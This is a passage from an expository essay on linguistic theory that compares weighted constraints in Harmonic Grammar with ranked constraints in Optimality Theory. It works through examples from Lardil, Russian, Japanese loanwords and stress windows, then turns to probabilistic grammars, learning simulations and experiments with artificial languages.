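This result depends on comparing candidates with one another. Pater, Bhatt and Potts (2007), in *Linguistic Optimization*, note that a grammar could instead accept any word whose harmony is above a threshold. If the threshold were −1.5 and each coda lowered harmony by 1, words could have one coda but not two. The French model of 1990 rated sentences by their level of harmony, so Pater's reply holds for the later version of Harmonic Grammar but not for the original.

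The other example comes from Lardil, an Aboriginal language of Australia that drops the final vowel of longer words, so that /yiliyili/ becomes *yiliyil*. Prince and Smolensky attribute this to a constraint called Free-V, which forbids pronouncing a word's final vowel. The shortened form violates three lower-ranked constraints: Parse, because a vowel is missing; NoCoda, because the last l is now a coda; and Align, because the end of the stored word no longer coincides with the end of a syllable. The full form *yiliyili* loses even though it violates only Free-V. Prince and Smolensky cite this example twice to show how strict the domination is. But weighted constraints pick the same winner if Free-V has a weight of 4 and the others have a weight of 1 each, because the shortened form then has a harmony of −3 and the full form −4.

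With other weights, the three weaker constraints could together outweigh Free-V, but Pater argues that in this case the resulting language is one that ranking can also produce. Dropping the final vowel always violates Align and Parse, so only violations of NoCoda can differ between words. The language would therefore drop final vowels except where this creates a coda, and ranking NoCoda above Free-V has the same effect.

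This seems right for the two candidates but not for the whole language. If NoCoda ranks above Free-V, and Free-V above Parse, then NoCoda also ranks above Parse, and the language loses all its codas. With weights of 2.9 for Free-V, 1.2 for Parse, 1 for Align and 0.8 for NoCoda, /yiliyili/ keeps its final vowel and other words keep their codas. Pater's Russian example is cleaner. Ident-Voice has a weight of 1.5, while Coda-Voice and the general constraint against voiced obstruents each have a weight of 1. A voiced coda violates both of these, for a total penalty of 2, and becomes voiceless. A voiced obstruent elsewhere violates only the general constraint and stays voiced. The two constraints together outweigh Ident-Voice, but the result is still the Russian pattern, which ranking Coda-Voice on top already produces.

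Whether real languages avoid trade-offs is an empirical question, and Japanese loanwords appear to contain a trade-off. Defenders of ranking needed an example of a pattern that weights produce but no language has. According to Pater and colleagues, Prince and Smolensky did not give one in either 1993 or 1997.

### The stress window

Géraldine Legendre, Antonella Sorace and Paul Smolensky supplied an example in 2006, in a chapter of *The Harmonic Mind*, a two-volume collection on the whole theory. As Pater presents it, the example has two constraints. Weight-to-Stress requires heavy syllables, here those that end in a consonant, to bear the stress. MainStressRight requires stress at the right edge of the word and counts one violation for each syllable between the stress and that edge. In a word made up of the heavy syllable *ban* and several light syllables *ta*, stressing *ban* costs one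 violation for every *ta*, while stressing the last syllable costs a single violation of Weight-to-Stress. With weights of 3.5 for Weight-to-Stress and 1 for MainStressRight, the outcome depends on the length of the word:

| Word | Harmony with stress on *ban* | Harmony with stress on the last *ta* |
|---|---|---|
| ban.ta.ta.ta | −3 | −3.5 |
| ban.ta.ta.ta.ta | −4 | −3.5 |

Stress falls on a heavy syllable if three light syllables follow it, but not if four do. No known language has such a four-syllable window. Ranking allows only two languages here, one that stresses the heavy syllable however far it is from the edge and one that always stresses the last syllable. Weights can set a window of any size, so two constraints are enough to produce infinitely many languages. The one-for-one exchange of violations that limited the coda example is missing here, because avoiding a single violation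 of Weight-to-Stress can require any number of violations of MainStressRight.

Pater finds the example less damaging than it looks. Three-syllable windows do exist, for instance in Macedonian and Pirahã, and no ranking of the stress constraints from early Optimality Theory produces them. Hyde (2012), in a study of accent in Ancient Greek, explains that they are hard to account for because most current theories of stress have no unit that regularly consists of three syllables, and that nobody has found a general account. With weights of 2.5 and 1, the two constraints above produce a three-syllable window. Larger windows might then be missing for some other reason, such as a shortage of long words from which children could learn them. This is only a suggestion. A child needs words of four syllables to detect a three-syllable window and words of five to detect a four-syllable one, so four-syllable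 words would have to be common enough to learn from and five-syllable words too rare.

Pater also objects to MainStressRight. Most constraints count one violation for each offending structure, but this one measures distance, and constraints of its type lead to wrong predictions in Optimality Theory too. In 2003 the phonologist John McCarthy proposed banning them, which would remove the example. The matter remains in dispute, and Hyde (2012) redefines these constraints to avoid their worst faults while still measuring distance.

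A ban would not solve the whole problem, as Pater and colleagues themselves show. Many languages have vowel harmony, in which the vowels of a word become alike in some feature (the name is unrelated to harmony scores). Suppose the penalty is 2.5 for a mismatch between neighbouring vowels and 1 for each vowel changed. If two vowels before a suffix differ from the suffix vowel, changing both adds a penalty of 2 and removes the mismatch, so they change. If there are three, changing them all adds a penalty of 3, so the word stays as it is. Neither constraint measures distance, yet the number of vowels determines the outcome, and Pater and colleagues know of no language in which it matters like this. They attribute this prediction to evaluating whole words at once, and propose evaluating them more locally. They also prove that weights produce only finitely many languages if there is an upper limit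 on violations, but these can still include many languages that no one will ever speak.

Evaluating whole words at once also causes problems for ranking. If NoCoda ranks above a constraint against reordering sounds, the invented word /apekto/ becomes *paketo*, with two pairs of sounds swapped, and no language does this. McCarthy's remedy is a grammar that makes one change at a time, and only if that change is an improvement. A single swap still leaves /apekto/ with a coda, so the grammar never makes the first swap. Pater notes that the remedy works equally well with weights.

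Optimality Theory does not always exclude unwanted stress windows either. Smolensky later extended it with local conjunction, which combines two constraints into a new one that a form violates only if it violates both in the same place. Pater points out in his 2009 review of *The Harmonic Mind* that conjoining MainStressRight with itself can yield windows of any size. The stress example therefore counts against weights only if one keeps distance-counting constraints and leaves out local conjunction.

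### Why would a network obey a ranking?

In a connectionist network, many weak connections can easily outweigh a strong one, so ranking is odd in a theory that grew out of connectionism. The 1993 manuscript has a section on why Optimality Theory "has nothing to do with connectionism", followed by one on why it is "deeply connected" to it. The connection is the maximisation of harmony. Prince and Smolensky called strict domination "quite unexpected and currently unexplainable from the connectionist perspective", and in a footnote they referred readers to the 1992 report for a possible line of explanation.

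In 1994, Smolensky and Tesar, in an abstract also titled *Optimality Theory*, still described strict domination as "as yet unexplained". Three years later, Prince and Smolensky wrote that the theory of networks should explain the principles of grammar as the behaviour of molecules explains the laws of heat, but conceded that it explained neither strict domination nor why all languages should share the same constraints.

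The theory's originators give no established reason why a network would obey strict domination. Exponentially spaced weights would make it behave as if it did, as long as violations stayed within limits, but the theory doesn't explain why the connections in a brain would have that spacing. According to Pater's review, Legendre, Sorace and Smolensky still saw formal difficulties in 2006 with building a network guaranteed to follow a ranking. The networks they presented for Prince and Smolensky's analyses of Berber syllables used weights.

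## Cumulative interaction: the return of weights

Strict domination excludes cumulative interaction, also called a gang effect, in which several violations of weaker constraints together outweigh a violation of a stronger one. The weaker violations may all be of one constraint, as in the stress window, or of different constraints. If real languages contain such patterns, a ranking of the same constraints cannot describe them. Pater's main example comes from Japanese words borrowed from English.

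### Bob, web and dog

Native Japanese words usually contain at most one voiced obstruent, a restriction known as Lyman's Law. They also lack voiced geminates, which are long consonants, written here with a colon. Loanwords can break either restriction. Speakers keep two voiced obstruents in *bobu* ("Bob") and a voiced geminate in *web:u* ("web"), and they reject versions with a devoiced consonant. But /dog:u/ ("dog") breaks both restrictions, and speakers may devoice the geminate and say *dok:u*. The linguist Kohei Nishimura discovered this pattern in 2003.

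Pater's analysis uses three constraints. Ident-Voice, familiar from the Russian example, has a weight of 1.5. OCP-Voice, which penalises a pair of voiced obstruents in a word, and Vce-Gem, which penalises a voiced geminate, each have a weight of 1.

| Stored form | Harmony if voicing stays | Harmony if one consonant devoices | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| /bobu/ | −1 (OCP-Voice) | −1.5 | *bobu* |
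| /web:u/ | −1 (Vce-Gem) | −1.5 | *web:u* |
| /dog:u/ | −2 (both) | −1.5 | *dok:u* |

No ranking of these constraints gives the same three winners. Ident-Voice must rank above OCP-Voice to protect *bobu* and above Vce-Gem to protect *web:u*, but then it also protects *dog:u*. Weights succeed because devoicing the geminate removes two violations at once. The example is strong because both weaker constraints are needed anyway to explain the form of native words.

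A defender of ranking can account for these words by adding a constraint. Nishimura himself used Smolensky's local conjunction to combine OCP-Voice and Vce-Gem into a constraint that a word violates only if it violates both. Ranked above Ident-Voice, this constraint devoices /dog:u/ and leaves the other two words unchanged. Pater objects that nobody has explained how learners would acquire conjoined constraints, so the analysis gives no reason why Japanese speakers should have adopted this one. He also objects that conjunction predicts unattested languages that weighted constraints do not.

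Weights cannot replace conjunction everywhere, though. In *The typological consequences of weighted constraints*, Bane and Riggle (2010) mention a pattern in which a suffix may have a falling tone only if the stem has none. Removing one falling tone always takes one change, so a weighted grammar removes all falling tones or none, as it does with codas. A conjoined constraint against two falling tones easily accounts for the pattern.

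### Counting possible languages

One Japanese pattern does not show how many other patterns weights would let in. With k constraints there are at most k! rankings to check, but there are infinitely many sets of weights. Christopher Potts, Pater and colleagues found a way round this in work published in 2010. Whenever a winner has to beat a rival, the weights must satisfy an inequality. The Japanese words require three:

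- w(Ident-Voice) > w(OCP-Voice)
- w(Ident-Voice) > w(Vce-Gem)
- w(OCP-Voice) + w(Vce-Gem) > w(Ident-Voice)

Linear programming, a standard method for solving sets of linear inequalities, either finds weights that satisfy every inequality or shows that no such weights exist. A computer can test combinations of outputs this way to list every language that a set of constraints allows for a given list of words.

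Bane and Riggle wrote software that does this for weights and rankings alike, and applied it to two models of syllable structure and one of stress:

| Model | Languages with ranking | Languages with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Syllables, 5 constraints | 12 | 23 |
| Syllables, 9 constraints | 136 | 632 |
| Stress, 12 constraints, words of up to 8 syllables | 152 | 36,846 |

A language here is a complete mapping from stored forms to pronunciations. Two languages without codas therefore count as different if one deletes a consonant that would otherwise be a coda and the other adds a vowel after it.

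Of the eleven languages that weights add to the smallest model, seven have familiar kinds of syllables. The other four share an odd inventory that allows a syllable made up of a vowel and a consonant (VC) but not a vowel alone (V). Suppose the penalty is 3 for deleting a sound, 4 for a syllable without an initial consonant, and 1 for a coda, and that the penalty for adding sounds is too high for that to be an option. The penalty for keeping /VC/ is then 4 + 1 = 5 and the penalty for deleting it is 3 + 3 = 6, so it stays. The penalty for keeping /V/ is 4 and the penalty for deleting it is 3, so it disappears. Under ranking, /VC/ survives only if the constraint against deletion is above the one that requires an initial consonant, and then /V/ survives as well. A ranking can keep /VC/ or delete /V/, but not both.

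The stress model, which Matthew Gordon designed for ranking, produces 24 of the 26 stress patterns in a database of 306 languages, and 128 patterns that are not in the database. With weights, the same constraints also produce languages in which stress switches from one edge of the word to the other as words get longer, and languages that stress the middle of the word. Most of the additional patterns come from constraints that measure distance, which McCarthy had already proposed banning. The syllable models contain no such constraints. In the nine-constraint model, most of the difference between ranking and weights disappeared when Bane and Riggle removed either the constraints against deletion or those against adding sounds. Removing the first kind left 26 languages with ranking and 28 with weights, and removing the second left 28 and 56. Phonologists can hardly do without either kind, so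 supporters of weights will find the syllable result harder to explain away than the stress result.

The totals still overstate the case against weights, because both theories had to use constraints chosen with ranking in mind. Pater argues that a weighted grammar can often use fewer and more general constraints, as it does in Japanese. A fair comparison would give each theory the constraints it needs to cover the attested languages, and would count ranking's conjoined constraints against it. Ranking can also make the outcome depend on counting where it should not. If a language requires all the sounds in a word to agree in nasality, and its next priority is to change as few of them as possible, the whole word becomes nasal or oral depending on which kind of sound is in the majority.

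A limit on weights might exclude some of the odd languages. Pater suggests requiring the winner's harmony to exceed that of every rival by some margin, which a speaker would need anyway if the weights fluctuated. With a margin of 0.5, a three-syllable stress window needs a weight of at least 2.5 and a four-syllable window needs at least 3.5. If no weight could exceed 3, languages could have three-syllable windows but not four-syllable ones. Without independent support for the value of 3, however, the limit would only restate the fact that larger windows are missing.

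The comparison also depends on which candidates a grammar evaluates. Suppose NoCoda has a weight of 2.5 and the constraint against swapping neighbouring sounds has a weight of 1. If the grammar evaluates whole words, /apekto/ becomes *paketo*, since the two swaps add up to a penalty of only 2, while /idapekto/ would need three swaps and so keeps its coda. Other weights would set the limit at any other number of swaps, whereas a ranking allows either none or as many as it takes. With McCarthy's step-by-step evaluation, /apekto/ stays as it is because no single swap removes its coda, but a word like /ekpo/ can still become *kepo* because one swap is enough. Weights and rankings then predict the same languages.

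### Probabilities in place of winners

Devoicing in /dog:u/ is optional, but the grammars described so far pick a single winner. Two versions of Harmonic Grammar give each candidate a probability instead. In a maximum entropy grammar, the probability of a candidate x is proportional to e raised to the power of its harmony:

P(x) = e^H(x) / Σ e^H(y)

The sum runs over all the candidates y. With Pater's weights, *dok:u* has a harmony of −1.5 and *dog:u* has a harmony of −2. Since e^−1.5 is about 0.223 and e^−2 is about 0.135, *dok:u* gets a probability of 0.62 and *dog:u* gets 0.38. For two candidates, this is the function used to calculate acceptability in the 1990 model of French, applied to the difference between the candidates' harmonies.

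The same weights predict the other two words poorly. The harmony of *bobu* is also only 0.5 higher than its rival's, so devoicing would get a probability of 0.38, although speakers reject it. To make only /dog:u/ vary, the weight of Ident-Voice has to be far above the weight of each other constraint and about equal to their sum. With weights of 10, 5 and 5, for example, *bobu* and *web:u* each have a probability of over 0.99, while *dog:u* and *dok:u* have 0.5 each.

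The other version, Noisy Harmonic Grammar, still picks the candidate with the highest harmony, but adds a small random number to each weight every time the speaker uses the grammar. *Zero-weighted constraints in Noisy Harmonic Grammar* (Hayes and Kaplan 2023) gives an example with two conflicting constraints whose weights are 4.95 and 4. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the first constraint prevails 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent.

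Both versions weaken the predictions about impossible languages. In the Russian example, no ranking or set of positive weights makes *pad* the output for /bad/. But e^H is never zero, so a maximum entropy grammar with the weights used there, 2 and 1, produces *pad* about 7 per cent of the time. Larger weights make this rarer but don't rule it out. Noise can have a similar effect by pushing a small weight below zero. With the same amount of noise as before, a weight of 0.5 falls below zero in 31 per cent of trials.

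Hayes and Kaplan repair the noisy version by setting negative weights to zero and repeating any trial that ends in a tie. *Pad* and candidates like it then never win. As a side effect, a constraint with a weight of zero still influences the outcome, because noise raises its weight above zero half the time. When they added such a constraint favouring the 75 per cent candidate, that candidate's share rose to 81 per cent. Without the repair, its share fell to 71 per cent, even though the constraint favoured it. They know of no language in which a constraint reverses its effect like this.

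### Learning the Japanese pattern

Ranking had a good learning method from early on. Tesar and Smolensky's Constraint Demotion finds a correct ranking whenever one exists, provided the learner has full information about the structure of the words, but it fails if pronunciations vary. For weights, linguists could take over a rule that goes back to the perceptron, a simple neural network of 1958. The learner hears a form, generates its own output from the same stored form and, if the two differ, adjusts each weight:

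new weight = old weight + r × (violations in the learner's form − violations in the heard form)

The learning rate r is a small number, such as 0.01. Suppose the learner hears *web:u* but produces *wep:u*. The mistaken form violates Ident-Voice, so that constraint's weight rises by 0.01. The correct form violates Vce-Gem, so its weight falls by 0.01. The rule has much the same guarantee of success as Constraint Demotion, and it also works with variable data. Paul Boersma's comparable method for noisy rankings can fail even on a simple pattern without variation.

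Pater used this rule to simulate how English loanwords entered Japanese. His learner had the three constraints above and a fourth, Voice, which penalizes all voiced obstruents. The program stored a value for each constraint, added noise to it, and used e raised to the noisy value as the weight, which kept the weights positive. The constraints against voicing started with a stored value of 10 and Ident-Voice with 0.

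The first phase stood for native Japanese. The learner received 100,000 examples in which /bobu/ became *pobu*, /web:u/ became *wep:u* and /dog:u/ became *dok:u*. In the second phase it heard the words as in English, with all their voiced consonants. Pater stopped after 400 examples:

| Weight | After phase 1 | After phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OCP-Voice | 12.18 | 4.08 |
| Vce-Gem | 12.18 | 4.41 |
| Ident-Voice | 0.14 | 8.63 |
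| Voice | 0.05 | below 0.01 |

At the end of the second phase, the learner kept the voicing in *bobu* and *web:u* more than 99 per cent of the time, but produced *dog:u* in only 51 per cent of trials and *dok:u* in 49 per cent, although it was given only *dog:u* in that phase. Each error had raised the weight of Ident-Voice and lowered the weights of the two constraints against voicing, so the weight of Ident-Voice exceeded each of theirs before it exceeded their sum. This explains how the pattern could arise when neither native nor English words treat /dog:u/ differently from the other two forms, a question the conjoined constraint leaves open.

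The result depends on when training stops. Mistakes on /dog:u/ would keep raising the weight of Ident-Voice, and with enough further examples *dok:u* should almost disappear. The simulation involves only three words, and Pater calls it a gross abstraction from real borrowing, but it predicts that learners should pass through stages of cumulative interaction. Some evidence for this comes from a child who, between 20 and 23 months of age, pronounced *keys*, *kiss* and *cat* with an initial t. The child replaced k only when the word had both a front vowel next and a following consonant made with the tip of the tongue, like t or s.

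### Experiments with invented languages

Words that break two restrictions are often rare, and speakers may dislike them for that reason alone. Breiss (2021), in *Constraint cumulativity in phonotactics*, avoided this problem by teaching English speakers small artificial languages. The 32 training words, such as *potu* and *meni*, followed two rules: the consonants were either both nasal or both non-nasal, and the vowels were either both front or both back. Participants then judged 48 new words, of which 24 followed both rules, eight broke only the consonant rule, eight only the vowel rule, and eight broke both.

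In the first experiment, with 33 participants in the final analysis, breaking the vowel rule lowered ratings by 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and breaking the consonant rule lowered them by 24. Words that broke both rules lost roughly the sum of the two. Under strict domination, the stronger consonant rule should decide, so words that broke both rules should do no worse than words that broke only the consonant rule. That difference, the direct test of the prediction, was not statistically significant in either the ratings or a yes-or-no task. It was significant in both tasks of a second experiment, with 34 participants and a consonant rule about sounds like s and sh, although 35 other recruits had failed to learn the rules.

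Breiss also tested repeated violations of the same rule, using four-syllable words and 58 participants. For the yes-or-no answers, a statistical model that distinguished one violation from two was about 141 times as likely to be the better model as a simpler one. For the ratings, it was about 33 times as likely. Together with the second experiment, this is good evidence that violations add up in people's judgements. It bears less directly on how people choose between pronunciations, which is what Prince and Smolensky designed strict domination to explain.

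However, simple addition does not always describe the judgements. In 2022, Breiss and Albright, in *Cumulative markedness effects and (non-)linearity in phonotactics*, taught 329 participants similar languages in which between 0 and 25 per cent of the training words broke each rule and none broke both. As exceptions became more common, participants grew more tolerant of words with one violation but judged words with two about as severely as before, so the second violation reduced a word's acceptability more than it would have by itself. The effect remained in a second experiment, where the training included as many words with two violations as chance would predict, so it did not depend on participants never having heard such words.

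A maximum entropy grammar can produce this effect if speakers have the option of not saying the word at all. If silence has a penalty of 5 and each violation a penalty of 3, a word with one violation has a harmony of −3 against −5 for silence, which gives it a probability of 0.88. A word with two violations has a harmony of −6, and its probability drops to 0.27, far below 0.88 squared, which is 0.78. If the rules are stricter, so that silence has a penalty of only 1.4, a word with two violations has a probability of 0.01, while squaring the probability for one violation gives 0.03, a difference that an experiment would hardly detect. In both cases harmony is a plain sum, and the second violation counts for more only because harmony is converted into a probability. The match with the experiment is approximate, because the participants gave ratings rather than probabilities.

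### Weights without a network

In 1990, Legendre and colleagues derived their soft rules from the harmony of a network. Most later work takes the weighted sum as given. The linguist lists the constraints and counts the violations, and an algorithm finds the weights. The perceptron rule comes from neural network research, but the grammar it adjusts has no distributed patterns of activity and no process that raises harmony. Pater's proposal also conflicts with the original theory's plan. Legendre, Sorace and Smolensky wrote in 2006 that Harmonic Grammar "is not and was never intended to be a theory of typology", and treated it as a bridge between the network and Optimality Theory. Pater replies that if weights can replace ranking, the integrated theory needs one grammatical formalism instead of two.

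Smolensky and the psycholinguist Matthew Goldrick kept the network. In their theory, Gradient Symbolic Computation, tensor products still encode structures as patterns of activity, but a symbol can be partly present, for example with an activity of 0.5. The theory therefore includes the blends that Gourley saw as a defect. The pull towards discrete structures, which Smolensky had added by 2012, gradually strengthens while the network processes a word.

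Smolensky and Goldrick applied this idea to French liaison in 2016. The final t of *petit* ("small") is silent in *petit copain* but pronounced in *petit ami*, both of which mean "boyfriend". They proposed that *petit* ends in a partly active t and that words like *ami* begin with a weak blend of several consonants, including t. To use invented numbers, suppose a consonant is pronounced only if its activity reaches 0.8. The t of *petit* has 0.5, which is too little before *copain*, but *ami* adds 0.4, for a total of 0.9. The two partial symbols add up, as two violations do in Japanese. Having to set these activities as well as the weights gives the theory more freedom, which makes it harder to exclude impossible languages.
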